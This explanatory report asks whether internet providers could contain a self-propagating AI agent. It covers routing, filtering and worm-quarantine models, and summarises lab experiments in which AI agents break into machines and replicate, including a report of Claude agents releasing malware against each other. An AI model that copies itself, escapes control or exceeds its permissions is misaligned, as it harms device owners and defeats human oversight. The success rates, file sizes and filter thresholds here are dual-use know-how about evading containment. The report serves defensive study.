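# Could Internet Routing and Network Operators Contain a Self-Propagating AI Agent?

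## How internet traffic is routed and what containing an AI agent would mean

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, such as those of home broadband providers, mobile companies, universities and cloud hosts. Each one decides which traffic to accept and where to send it. A self-propagating AI agent is AI-driven software that gets into other machines and runs copies of itself there without human help. Nobody has reported testing on the open internet whether network operators could isolate such an agent once it had begun to spread, so any answer has to draw on evidence from related problems.

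Whether network operators could contain an AI agent matters because its maker may be unable to switch it off. Most people use AI models over the internet, on servers that the maker owns or rents, and the maker can switch the model off there. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model's files, which include its weights, the numbers produced by training. The maker can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computer. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They expected such a replicator to be hard to stop because there is "no centralized point to shut off". The director of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities,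 made a stronger claim, quoted by Landymore in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

The network is the obvious next place to look for a way to stop a self-propagating AI agent, because copies running on other people's machines still have to cross someone's network to reach new machines.

### The path of a packet

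Data crosses the internet in small chunks called packets, usually no more than about 1,500 bytes each. Every packet has a header that gives the addresses of its sender and destination. Suppose a TV box in a house in Leeds sends one packet to a rented server in Frankfurt.

The packet first reaches the home router, which normally replaces the sending device's private address with a public address that the whole household shares. Nobody outside the home can then tell from the address which device sent the packet. The packet then goes to the access provider, the company that sells the household its connection. Only this company can match the address to a customer and a street. It can drop the packet, slow it down or disconnect the household.

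The access provider has no cable of its own to Frankfurt, so it pays a transit provider, a network that sells other networks a path to the rest of the internet. The transit provider's routers handle many millions of packets each second. They can drop this one, but its source address traces only to a British broadband company, and the transit provider has no contract with the household.

In Frankfurt, the transit provider hands the packet to the hosting company at an internet exchange point (IXP), a site where many networks connect to pass traffic directly to each other. An IXP is essentially a very large switch. It does not choose its members' routes, but it can close a member's port, and some IXPs will discard traffic at a member's request. The hosting company delivers the packet to the server, though it can also drop it. Because it owns the hardware, it is the only one of these operators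 that can turn the server off.

No central point carries all internet traffic. Traffic between two computers often takes different routes in each direction, so a company in the middle may see only half of a conversation. A lot of traffic also skips transit providers and exchange points, because big content companies run private links to the large access providers or put servers inside those providers' networks.

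### How networks agree on routes

An autonomous system (AS) is a network, or group of networks, under one operator with one routing policy. More than 70,000 ASes are active, each with its own number. Networks announce and route IP addresses in blocks called prefixes. In the prefix 203.0.113.0/24, for example, all addresses share the first 24 of their 32 bits. The other 8 bits can vary, so the prefix contains 2⁸ = 256 addresses.

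Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which prefixes they can reach. Say the Frankfurt hosting company is AS 64500 and holds the prefix above. It announces the prefix to its neighbours with the path "64500". The transit provider, AS 64501, adds its own number to the front and passes the announcement to the access provider as "64501 64500". The access provider may also receive an announcement for the same prefix from a second transit provider with a longer path, say "64502 64503 64500". It usually chooses the route it prefers commercially, or the shorter path if the preference is equal, and its routers send packets along that route. If the hosting company withdraws the announcement, its neighbours pass the withdrawal along. Within minutes, most routers have no entry for those addresses and drop packets sent to them.

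No one controls the whole system. Each network uses route filters, which are rules for which announcements it accepts or passes on. A network that announces a prefix for a criminal customer stays reachable as long as enough neighbours accept the announcement. In IPv4, the older and still very common addressing scheme, most networks ignore BGP announcements of blocks smaller than 256 addresses, so withdrawing the route to one infected machine would ordinarily cut off 255 other addresses too. Operators have built more precise tools on top of BGP, such as blackholing and FlowSpec, which spread requests to discard particular traffic. They have also built RPKI, a system of signed records of who may announce which prefix.

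### Rerouting, filtering and disconnecting

Talk of "blocking" or "cutting off" a machine blurs three different powers.

Changing a route alters where packets for a given destination go, or whether they arrive at all. If a provider withdraws the prefix that contains an infected machine, that machine can still send packets, but replies no longer reach it. Most connections start with a two-way exchange, so they fail immediately. An attack that fits into a single packet needs no reply and would still get through.

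A packet filter drops traffic by features such as address, protocol or port number, without changing the routes. The port number indicates which service on the receiving machine a packet is for. Encrypted web traffic, for example, mostly uses port 443. If a worm gets in through one little-used port, a filter on that port can stop it across a whole network, even if nobody knows which machines are infected. The same filter on port 443 would block most of the web.

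The company that holds a customer's contract decides whether to disconnect them. It can disconnect a single household, but doing so cuts off every device there, infected or not, and someone must first identify the household.

Different companies hold these powers. A transit provider can reroute and filter traffic for thousands of networks at once but has no household customers to disconnect, while an access provider can disconnect only its own customers. An order to cut an AI agent off the internet would therefore have to specify which of these actions to take, which companies must take them and which addresses to target.

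### What an operator can see

Most internet traffic is encrypted, and the network operators that carry it do not hold the keys. They can still read packet headers, because routers need them to forward traffic. The headers show the source and destination addresses, the protocol and usually the ports. Operators can also measure the volume of data and the size and timing of packets, and they can sometimes see the name of the site a device looks up. Large networks rarely record this information for every packet. Instead, they sample the traffic, often one packet in a thousand or fewer, and use the sample to estimate how much data passed between addresses.

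An operator cannot read an encrypted stream to tell whether it carries a film, a software update or the weights of an AI model, and the stream's size does not always reveal this either. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get itself, or a model like it, running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Stored at four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about as much as a high-definition film, so it is normal for a TV box to download that much in an evening. It is more unusual for one to upload that much to a stranger's address. At 20 megabits per second the upload takes half an hour, and a provider that was looking for it could notice. But Zhou and Freeman point out that a copy could also fetch its weights afresh from a public site, which would be an ordinary download.

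An operator also sees only what crosses its own equipment. When an infected laptop attacks a printer on the same home or office network, the packets never reach the provider.

### From worms to self-propagating AI agents

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Some worms need a victim to do something, such as open an email attachment, while others need no action from the victim (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, their study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the economic damage that worms could do if AI helped people write them. It covers only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release.

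A self-propagating AI agent uses its model to help it spread. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, on recent experiments of this kind: "more a worm with a planner attached". The planner matters to network operators because copies of a conventional worm tend to attack the same weakness in the same way, so one filter can work against all of them, whereas an agent can examine each machine and try whatever seems to fit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which single break-in attempts often failed, but the active copies kept returning to difficult targets until something worked. The trial counted a copy as working only if the agent had placed its code on the new machine, installed what the code needed and started a replica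 that ran independently.

An AI system that only writes and releases a worm is not self-propagating by this standard, because the AI itself stays where it was. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model, given conflicting goals for the same software, released self-replicating malware against each other. That is alarming, but if only the malware spreads, network operators face a familiar kind of worm.

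Agents also differ in how much data they must copy to spread. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and an open-source framework, and that call a language model running elsewhere. They need to copy only the text files, which are tiny and easy to miss in traffic, but whoever runs the model can close their account. An agent that carries its own model weights has to transfer more data but doesn't depend on an outside model.

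Whether a person or the agent itself started the spread matters a lot for prevention but less for containing it on the network, because routers handle the packets in the same way in both cases. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study from Palisade Research, distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The second case is a loss of control. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, defines this as AI systems operating outside human control in ways that neither developers nor users intended.

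### Four aims of containment

"Containing" an agent can mean several things, and a measure that achieves one may do nothing for another. Vermeer lists three purposes for a response to a rogue AI: to hinder its actions, to stop or slow its spread, and to eradicate it. Contact between copies deserves a place of its own, which makes four aims:

1. Stop new infections, by keeping copies from reaching machines they have not yet entered.
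2. Cut contact between copies, and between copies and anything they rely on, such as a command server (a machine from which infected machines take instructions) or a model running elsewhere.
3. Stop harm to targets, such as break-ins, fraud, or floods of traffic that knock a service offline.
4. Eradicate the agent, by removing every running or stored copy.

The first three aims involve packets that must travel between places, so the networks in between have a chance to stop them. Even partial success helps, because if half of all infection attempts fail, the outbreak grows more slowly and people have more time to repair their machines. An important exception to the third aim is that a worm already inside a machine can destroy files without sending another packet. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively,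 and both did this damage by making data unusable on the machines they had entered.

Network measures cannot eradicate an agent, because each copy is a set of files on a disk and a process on a chip, and dropping packets changes neither. An agent that carries its own weights can keep running while its connection is blocked and resume where it left off when the block ends. Removing it requires someone with access to the machine, whether the owner, a manufacturer that can push out an update, or a hosting company that can wipe its own server. Cutting the connection can hinder removal, since a manufacturer's update has to arrive over the same line. Someone also has to find the machines first, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks this would probably be impractical for hidden clusters run by agents with expert hacking skills.

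A few missed copies matter because growth is exponential. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of machines infected by a small household-device replicator to double over a period of days early in an outbreak. If that period is three days, and a clean-up removes 99 percent of the copies but leaves the machines as vulnerable as before, the replicator would return to its old numbers in log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about twenty days. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says more generally that risks of this kind may be especially hard to reverse. Network operators would have to maintain containment until the clean-up was nearly complete, or until enough machines were no longer vulnerable.

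### The available evidence

No public report has yet documented a self-propagating AI agent loose on the internet. As recently as October 2026, Zhou and Freeman wrote that small replicators might soon be possible. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic modelled its malware experiment on behaviour it had already seen in real deployments, but this does not establish that agents copied themselves there.

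All the evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind has different gaps. Laboratory tests use real AI agents, but on machines set up by the researchers and with no internet provider trying to stop them. Records of past worms, of quarantine by providers and of operations against command servers involve real operators and customers, but the programs could not plan. Mathematical models can estimate how many networks would have to take part in a filter, but they rely on assumptions about how a worm finds its victims that may not fit an agent. Measurements of routing controls show what networks have installed, but little about how fast they would use it in an emergency. Route leaks, in which announcements spread beyond the networks they were meant for, and national shutdowns show how much traffic a routing change can divert or stop when no adversary is trying to get around it. Policy studies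 reason from all of these. Vermeer's considers only extreme options that the United States could take alone and at short notice, such as a global internet shutdown. It deliberately leaves out more local options such as dividing up networks, which is much closer to what operators do every day.

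## Laboratory tests of AI systems that copy themselves

In less than two years, researchers went from asking AI systems to start a second copy of themselves to releasing them on isolated networks of vulnerable machines. The results give network operators some idea of how fast an agent might spread, how much data it would move and what it would depend on.

### Copying without a break-in

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two AI systems to "replicate yourself" and then left them alone. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that a system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in nine. Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, 11 of which copied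 themselves. Some of the successful models had as few as 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. Models that were more capable overall also tended to be better at copying themselves.

The Fudan systems copied themselves using ordinary commands on a computer they already had access to, so they did not have to break into anything. A worm has to copy itself onto machines whose owners haven't agreed to it.

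In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities: getting resources, stealing model weights, starting a copy on new hardware and keeping it running for a long time. The five leading models they tested could do many of the tasks, but the team concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

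### Breaking into the next machine

Palisade Research's tests, published in May 2026, also required the agent to break into another computer. It had to exploit a weakness in a web application, then start a working copy of a language model on that computer, with the software and instructions that made it an agent. The copy could then attack the next machine. Live Science noted that the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them deliberately vulnerable targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year.

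The 81 percent success rate is for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model whose weights are not public, so the agent copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead of its own. The new copy would have to rely on Qwen for its next break-in, and Qwen was much worse at breaking in. When Qwen models carried out the whole process, Palisade Research found that a version with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts, and a newer one with 27 billion succeeded in 33 percent.

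That 33 percent matters more for containment because nobody can switch off the smaller Qwen model remotely. A worm can also retry after a failure, which makes the figure less reassuring. If each attempt had an independent 33 percent chance, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.67⁵ ≈ 0.86. Real attempts on the same machine are probably not independent, because the model may be unable to exploit some weaknesses however often it tries.

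### No single weakness to filter

The closest thing to an outbreak so far is a worm that a team led from the University of Toronto released in its laboratory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026, describes 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines imitating servers, office computers and small connected devices. The worm started from one machine and had no human help. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.

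The agent identified the right weakness in 82 percent of individual attacks but gained full control in only 44 percent, mostly because the code it wrote contained errors. Once it had control, it got a copy running 88 percent of the time, using tools the researchers had written for this step.

Some of the machines ran software with published flaws, and others had default passwords or careless settings. The agent worked out an attack for each one, so a network operator could not have stopped it with a single filter. The team also set up three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The agent took full control in 41 of 67 attempts when it could read public information about those flaws. A filter that blocks current attacks may therefore do little against attacks that use newly published flaws.

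Blocking a port would not have helped in Palisade's tests either, because all the break-ins there went through web applications.

The Toronto worm left recognisable traces that network monitoring could detect, including connections on unusual ports. But the researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding. They expect that someone building such a worm to do damage could make it much harder to detect.

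The test network was also easier to attack than a real company's in other ways. Every machine had at least one weakness that the agent could exploit, none ran antivirus or other active defences, and each could reach all the others directly. A real company has many machines without an obvious way in, and often keeps departments on separate parts of the network. The 62 percent figure measures what the agent can do with vulnerable machines once it finds them, so it isn't an estimate of how much of a real network the agent would take over.

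### From data-centre chips to TV boxes

The Toronto worm's model ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. This one had 80 gigabytes of memory, and very few people have a GPU that large at home. Only 5 of the 33 machines stood in for computers with such a chip. Copies of the worm on the other 28 sent their queries to a machine that had one and switched to another if it became unavailable, so there was no central server to seize.

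In the main runs, the model ran entirely on GPUs that the researchers had set up in advance, so the worm may have spread faster than one that had to find its own GPUs. In a separate test of that step, the agent set up its own working model on a GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

A copy without a GPU can't plan anything when it loses contact with the machines that do its reasoning. If the copy and those machines are in different places, a network operator can disable the copy by cutting the connection, without knowing how any of them became infected. If they are all inside the same company, their messages never reach an internet provider, so the company's own IT staff have to act.

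Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic tested whether a model could run without GPUs. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them, since no single box had enough memory for it. The model ran slowly, producing 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The researchers estimate that two million such boxes would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU, according to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Criminals have already built a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of that size.

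All 15 boxes in the experiment shared one local network. Few homes contain 15 TV boxes, so a real agent of this kind would usually have to split one model across several households. To generate each token, the boxes would then have to send packets between homes, and the homes' access providers could interrupt that traffic.

Zhou and Freeman tested copying on a separate, firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The TV boxes did not copy anything. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the fifth, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). No other open-weight model that Zhou and Freeman tried completed the whole process.

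This test was much simpler than a real outbreak. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the devices had an open port with no login, which led Zhou and Freeman to call their result an upper bound. GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small to run it. It installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on them.

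Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said that it showed no self-replication. He is largely right about self-replication, because GLM-5.2, the model that did the planning, stayed on one server. An operator could therefore have stopped this outbreak by cutting the devices off from that server. Kurtzer also objected that the researchers had told the agents to spread. That is a fair criticism of the test as evidence that AI systems will go rogue, but it matters little for containment.

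Zhou and Freeman think small models will soon be able to do the planning themselves. They found that open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters had been gaining about 13.7 points a year on a general index of AI ability. If that continues, a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, and Huxiu points out that a score on the index does not translate directly into a success rate for attacks.

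Small models also improved when earlier copies left them notes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that their success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. An outbreak could therefore become more effective as it went on, even if nobody updated the model.

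### Days rather than minutes

A conventional worm can spread about as fast as the network allows. The AI agents in these tests were much slower because they had to work out what to do. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network.

The delay would be even longer on TV boxes. Huxiu reports that at 0.39 tokens per second, setting up the model on one new device would take 71 to 150 hours, or roughly three to six days. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation of a doubling time measured in days.

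The Toronto results are harder to turn into a growth rate. The number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line at first, then levelled off as the easy targets ran out. If every copy had kept producing new copies at the same rate, the line would have curved upwards. The network may have been too small to show this, or the copies may have interfered with each other. Growth from 1 machine to about 21 in a week is an average of one doubling every 1.6 days, but this figure is a poor guide to how an agent would spread among millions of machines.

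Several days would give network operators time to contact each other, agree on a filter and install it, which is impossible if a worm peaks within minutes. But slow spread is also harder to detect. A worm that tries thousands of addresses per second causes congestion that engineers notice immediately. An agent that spends hours on one target sends far less traffic, so the first few days might pass before anyone knew there was an outbreak.

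The delay will also shrink. The Toronto team expects its worm's successors to spread faster as chips and models become more efficient. Even today, an agent that found good GPUs would run much faster than one on TV boxes.

### The size of the files

Experts who spoke to Live Science doubted that a model could move between machines unnoticed. They said its files can run to hundreds of gigabytes and transfers of that size would look suspicious.

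This is a good argument about the largest models. Nolan writes that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, a model that size would take up 2.5 terabytes, and uploading it over an ordinary home connection would take more than eleven days.

At the other extreme, some models are very small but not very competent. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 768-megabyte model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer and gave it three devices to control. It followed its rules at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not one of the three and did not exist. This model seems unlikely to be able to plan a break-in.

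The table shows how long one copy of each model takes to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second and over a server connection of 1 gigabit per second. All sizes except Saxton's assume four bits per parameter. Less compressed versions can be up to four times as large.

| Model | Size | Home upload | Server upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters (Saxton's home computer) | 0.77 GB | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
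| 8 billion (installed in Anthropic's replication test) | 4 GB | 27 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 27 billion (Palisade's smaller Qwen model) | 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| 122 billion (Palisade's larger Qwen model) | 61 GB | 7 hours | 8 minutes |
| 5 trillion (a very large model in a data centre) | 2,500 GB | 11.6 days | 5.6 hours |

Mid-sized models are the problem for operators who try to detect copying by transfer size. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model could break into a computer and copy itself a third of the time. Its compressed files would take an hour and a half to upload from a home, or about two minutes to send between two rented servers. That is a large upload, but backups of home videos are also large, and an operator who looked only for transfers of hundreds of gigabytes would miss it.

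A copy that downloads its weights from a public site, the option Zhou and Freeman raised, avoids the upload. It then depends on the site, whose staff can remove the file or limit access to it. Doing so would also affect the model's other users, though, and popular open-weight models are usually available from more than one place.

The Toronto worm sent only its code to machines without a GPU. The copies on those machines had no weights of their own and relied on another machine to do their reasoning. An operator would be more likely to notice their regular messages to that machine than the original transfer.

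File size is therefore a real obstacle for an agent that runs on a very large model, but only a modest one if the model is small. This obstacle shrinks as small models improve, because the same 4-gigabyte file can hold a more capable model each year.

### When the maker can still switch it off

AI companies could have stopped some of the agents in these tests without help from a network operator. Claude Opus 4.6 runs only on services that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic could close the account of an agent that used it. OpenAI could do the same to an agent that used GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 33 percent of Palisade's trials.

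Developers can also monitor their own servers. They know which machines run the model and who is using it, and they have the authority to turn those machines off. An automatic shutdown system can work there because it controls the hardware. Someone still has to notice the problem or build a system that detects it, but developers don't need thousands of independent networks to cooperate.

Controls at the companies that sell access to AI models don't work against an open-weight model running on strangers' machines, which is why the Toronto team avoided commercial AI services. The team concluded that even perfect controls at those companies would not have stopped its worm.

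In Palisade's tests with Opus, closing the account would have stopped the original agent, but any copy already running on Qwen's weights could have kept going. A developer's shutdown system is therefore most useful before the first successful copy. After that, the networks between the infected machines become much more important for containing the agent.

### How the Toronto team kept its worm in

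The Toronto researchers contained an AI worm by controlling its network. Their main rule blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless they had allowed it. When the agent tried to download software, it received files from a local store instead of the internet. A second set of blocks covered the physical servers, and a separate check prevented the agent from starting outside the test environment.

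All of these controls were outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not change them. This was a sensible precaution, because the agent rewrote its own code several times after an attack or copying attempt failed. An internet provider has a similar advantage. Its routers are separate from its customers' computers, so an agent that takes over a laptop does not automatically gain control of the network that carries the laptop's traffic.

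But the provider can't use the same rule. The Toronto team knew in advance what its machines needed and could block everything else. Broadband customers expect to reach any address on the internet at any time, so a provider that blocked all traffic by default couldn't sell its service. The provider could apply a similar rule to one infected household by placing it in a walled garden, a restricted network that lets the customer reach little except help with removing the infection. But it would first have to find out which households were infected.

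## Mathematical models of stopping a worm inside the network

Besides finding infected machines, network operators need to know how quickly they must block them and how many networks must take part. Computer scientists took up both questions after July 2001, when the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. They used equations from the study of infectious diseases and simulated both outbreaks and defences. Most of the worms they modelled followed a fixed program, so only some of the results apply to an AI agent.

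### The epidemic equation

A scanning worm finds victims by trying one internet address after another, often at random. The simplest model of its spread is:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

N is the number of machines the worm can infect, and I is the number it has infected by time t. The left side, dI/dt, is the number of new infections per unit of time. The contact rate β (beta) is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The share of those machines not yet infected is 1 − I/N.

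IPv4 has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, so a random attempt reaches one of the N vulnerable machines with probability N/2³². If each infected machine makes r attempts per second, then β = rN/2³² per second. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) modelled a worm like Code Red with N = 360,000 and r = 10. This gives β ≈ 0.00084 per second, or about 3 per hour, so an infected machine finds its first victim after about 20 minutes on average.

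At first, almost none of the vulnerable machines have the worm, so 1 − I/N is close to 1 and the outbreak grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2/β, about 14 minutes in this example. Growth is fastest when the worm has infected half of the machines, at 3 × 180,000 × 0.5 = 270,000 new infections per hour. Once it has infected 350,000, about 97 percent of its contacts are with machines that already have it, and the rate falls to about 29,000 per hour. A graph of I over time is therefore S-shaped.

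Defenders have their best chance early, while the worm is still spreading slowly. Starting from one machine, this worm would infect only about 400 in the first two hours but half of all vulnerable machines in just over four. The real Code Red took longer, about fourteen hours to infect its 360,000 machines, so Moore and colleagues' time limits are probably somewhat stricter than stopping that worm would have required.

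### Blocking by address and by content

Moore and colleagues varied a containment system's reaction time, its blocking method, and the number of networks it covered. Reaction time runs from a machine's infection until filters are working, and includes the time needed to detect the infection and tell everyone taking part. The filters can block by address, dropping all packets from a list of infected machines, or by content, dropping any packet that contains a signature (a piece of data characteristic of the worm).

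They called a defence completely effective if the worm had infected no more than 1 percent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They chose 24 hours because they thought specialists would need at least that long to develop and deploy a way of cleaning infected machines.

In the best case, where every uninfected machine used the filters, blocking by address contained the Code Red-like worm if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. Blocking by content contained it with a reaction time of up to two hours.

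With address blocking, defenders have to list each infected machine's address quickly, because each new copy can spread until its own address is on the list. If they list the address within 20 minutes, the machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. If they take 30 minutes, it infects about 1.5 others, and the outbreak grows.

With content blocking, defenders need to capture only one copy of the worm, because its signature then stops all the others. The time limit is therefore how long the worm takes to infect 1 percent of vulnerable machines, or 3,600. According to the equation, this would take about 2.7 hours in an average outbreak. Moore and colleagues' limit is shorter because they planned for outbreaks that start unusually fast. With no defence, the worm infected an average of 55 percent of vulnerable machines in four hours, but more than 80 percent in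 the fastest 5 percent of outbreaks.

Defenders have much less time to stop a faster worm. To limit a worm making 100 attempts per second to 10 percent of vulnerable machines, they would have 3 minutes to block by address or 18 minutes to block by content. At 1,000 attempts per second, even content blocking would have to start within two minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that the response would have to be automatic.

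### The paths that stay open

These limits assume that every network takes part. To find out what happens when some don't, Moore and colleagues reconstructed the internet from the day Code Red took off, using a routing table with 11,582 autonomous systems. They assigned 338,652 of the machines that Code Red had infected to the networks they belonged to, and assumed that traffic always took the path through the fewest networks. In the model, participating networks began blocking traffic by content after two hours.

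Filters at the edge of customer networks, such as those of companies, worked poorly. Even when the customers of 75 percent of autonomous systems had them, the worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at large internet providers worked much better, because these providers also carry traffic between other networks. The worm reached only a minority of vulnerable machines when the 20 largest providers used filters, and less than 5 percent when the 40 largest did.

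The epidemic equation helps explain why a few missing providers matter so much. If filters cover a share c of the paths between vulnerable machines, the worm can still spread along the rest at a rate of roughly (1 − c)β. The 10 largest providers covered 88.3 percent of paths. A worm with β = 3 per hour could still double every two hours through the remaining 11.7 percent, or eleven times in the last 22 hours of the day. The 40 largest covered 98.2 percent, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 13 hours and allow fewer than two doublings in the same period. This estimate is rough because it assumes the unfiltered paths are spread evenly across the internet.

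The 100 largest providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but a faster worm that made 100 attempts per second still infected at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted.

The list of providers would be different today. The 40 largest transit providers may also cover a smaller share of paths than in 2001, because the internet now has more than six times as many autonomous systems and much of its traffic bypasses transit providers over private links.

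### Limiting the speed of a worm

Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed a defence that does not need a signature. An ordinary computer makes few connections to new machines and often returns to ones it has contacted recently. A scanning worm tries as many new machines as it can, so a limit on new contacts slows the worm while leaving most normal traffic alone.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes building such a throttle and testing it against a real worm, Nimda, on an isolated network of 16 computers. Each computer could connect freely to the five addresses it had contacted most recently. Other connections waited in a queue that released one per second, and if the queue reached 100, the throttle refused all new connections. The throttle stopped Nimda on a single computer in a quarter of a second.

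Without throttles, Nimda infected all 16 computers in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the computers gave little protection. With throttles on three quarters, the worm infected about half of the computers in the same time. It did not spread when every computer had a throttle.

*Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) estimated how much a throttle could slow a worm on a larger scale. Nimda tried to connect to about 400 new machines per second, so a limit of one per second would slow it by a factor of 400. An outbreak that had taken a day would take more than a year. The paper noted that throttling only works if the worm's traffic differs from normal traffic.

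An AI agent's rate of new connections might not differ enough from that of normal traffic for a rate limit to contain it. A limit of one new connection per second still allows 86,400 a day, so it would barely slow an agent that spent as long on each target as the Toronto worm did.

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, studied the cruder approach of blocking any machine that looked suspicious and automatically releasing it a few seconds later. They simulated a very fast worm, modelled on SQL Slammer, spreading among 75,000 vulnerable machines. Their detector took an average of 5 seconds to catch an infected machine and then blocked it for 10, so infected machines spent about two-thirds of their time blocked. This tripled the worm's doubling time from about 10 seconds to 30. The detector also blocked each healthy machine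 by mistake about twice a day, but only for 10 seconds each time.

These short blocks also make it easier to stop an outbreak by cleaning machines. A worm causes a major outbreak only if it infects machines faster than people can clean them. With Zou and colleagues' settings, the blocks reduce the cleaning rate needed to prevent a major outbreak by more than half.

### Networks that warn each other

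A network can prepare for an attack if others warn it. Nojiri, Rowe and Levitt's 2003 paper *Cooperative Response Strategies for Large Scale Attack Mitigation* proposed a "friend protocol" for sending attack reports to sites that the worm had not yet infected.

The following year, Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, using 600 simulated outbreaks on 100 small networks. Each network sent alerts to a chosen group of others and started filtering once it had received enough alerts. The alerts came too late against the fastest randomly scanning worm, which infected 80 percent of machines before the filters stopped it. Adding a limit on new connections slowed the worm enough for the alerts to get ahead of it, and this combination worked best.

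Limiting connections did nothing against the slowest worm, which never exceeded the limit. It also did little against worms that mostly attacked machines on their own network, since that traffic did not pass through the filter. Alerts alone worked against slow worms if each network shared them with about half of the others. This result is more encouraging for containing an AI agent, provided that someone can detect its attacks.

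*Protecting Networks from Single-Packet Worms* (Irwin, 2005) simulated routers that filtered a worm small enough to fit in one packet, assuming they could identify it perfectly. In realistic simulations, the routers protected more than half of the network, and more than 80 percent when they could warn each other. But in some cases, they took too long to identify the worm and gave no noticeable protection.

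*Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense* (Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari, 2005) used software to check every possible sequence of infections in a model with at most nine networks, whereas a simulation covers only the outbreaks that researchers choose to run. The worm in the model could choose its targets in any way. The only guarantee the paper could prove in every completed test was that either all infected networks would eventually start filtering or at least one network would stay uninfected.

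A worm that knew how the defence worked could usually infect every network if filtering required more than one alert. Starting the filters after a single alert always prevented this, but it also meant that one false alarm would start them.

### Two minutes or a month

SQL Slammer infected roughly 75,000 machines in 2003. Reaching that number from one machine takes log₂(75,000) ≈ 16.2 doublings. Slammer's infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and at that rate 16.2 doublings take a little over two minutes. An agent that doubled its infections every two days would need about a month. The two-day figure is an assumption, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices.

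The table compares these two cases with Moore and colleagues' Code Red-like worm. The figures assume that infections keep doubling at a steady rate, without slowing as vulnerable machines run out.

| | Slammer | Code Red-like worm | AI agent (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 14 minutes | 2 days |
| From 1 to 75,000 machines | 2.3 minutes | 3.7 hours | 32 days |
| From 1,000 to 75,000 machines | 53 seconds | 1.4 hours | 12 days |
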